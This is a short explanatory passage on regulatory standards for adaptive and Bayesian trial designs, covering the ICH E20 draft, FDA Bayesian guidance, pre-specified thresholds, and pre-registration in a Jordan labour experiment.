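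Regulators in the United States, Europe, Japan and elsewhere agree common standards through the International Council for Harmonisation. In June 2025 the council issued E20, a draft guideline on adaptive designs for trials meant to confirm that a treatment works. Its principles are similar to those in the FDA's guidance, and under it companies should also explain why an adaptive design is better than a simpler one.

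The FDA followed in January 2026 with draft guidance on Bayesian methods. A company using these methods still cannot choose its prior or success threshold after seeing the data. Sokolova and colleagues, who discuss the draft, stress that a confirmatory Bayesian trial needs thresholds fixed in advance and simulations of its error rates. Regulators usually want the false-positive rate in such trials to be at most 5%, or 2.5% for a one-sided test. Both E20 and the Bayesian guidance came out as drafts for comment, so a company should check for final versions before settling on a design.

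A labour ministry doesn't need this kind of approval, but it can adopt similar practices. Before the Jordan experiment began, Quinn and colleagues filed their design and main outcomes in a public registry, and they later released the code that assigned the treatments.
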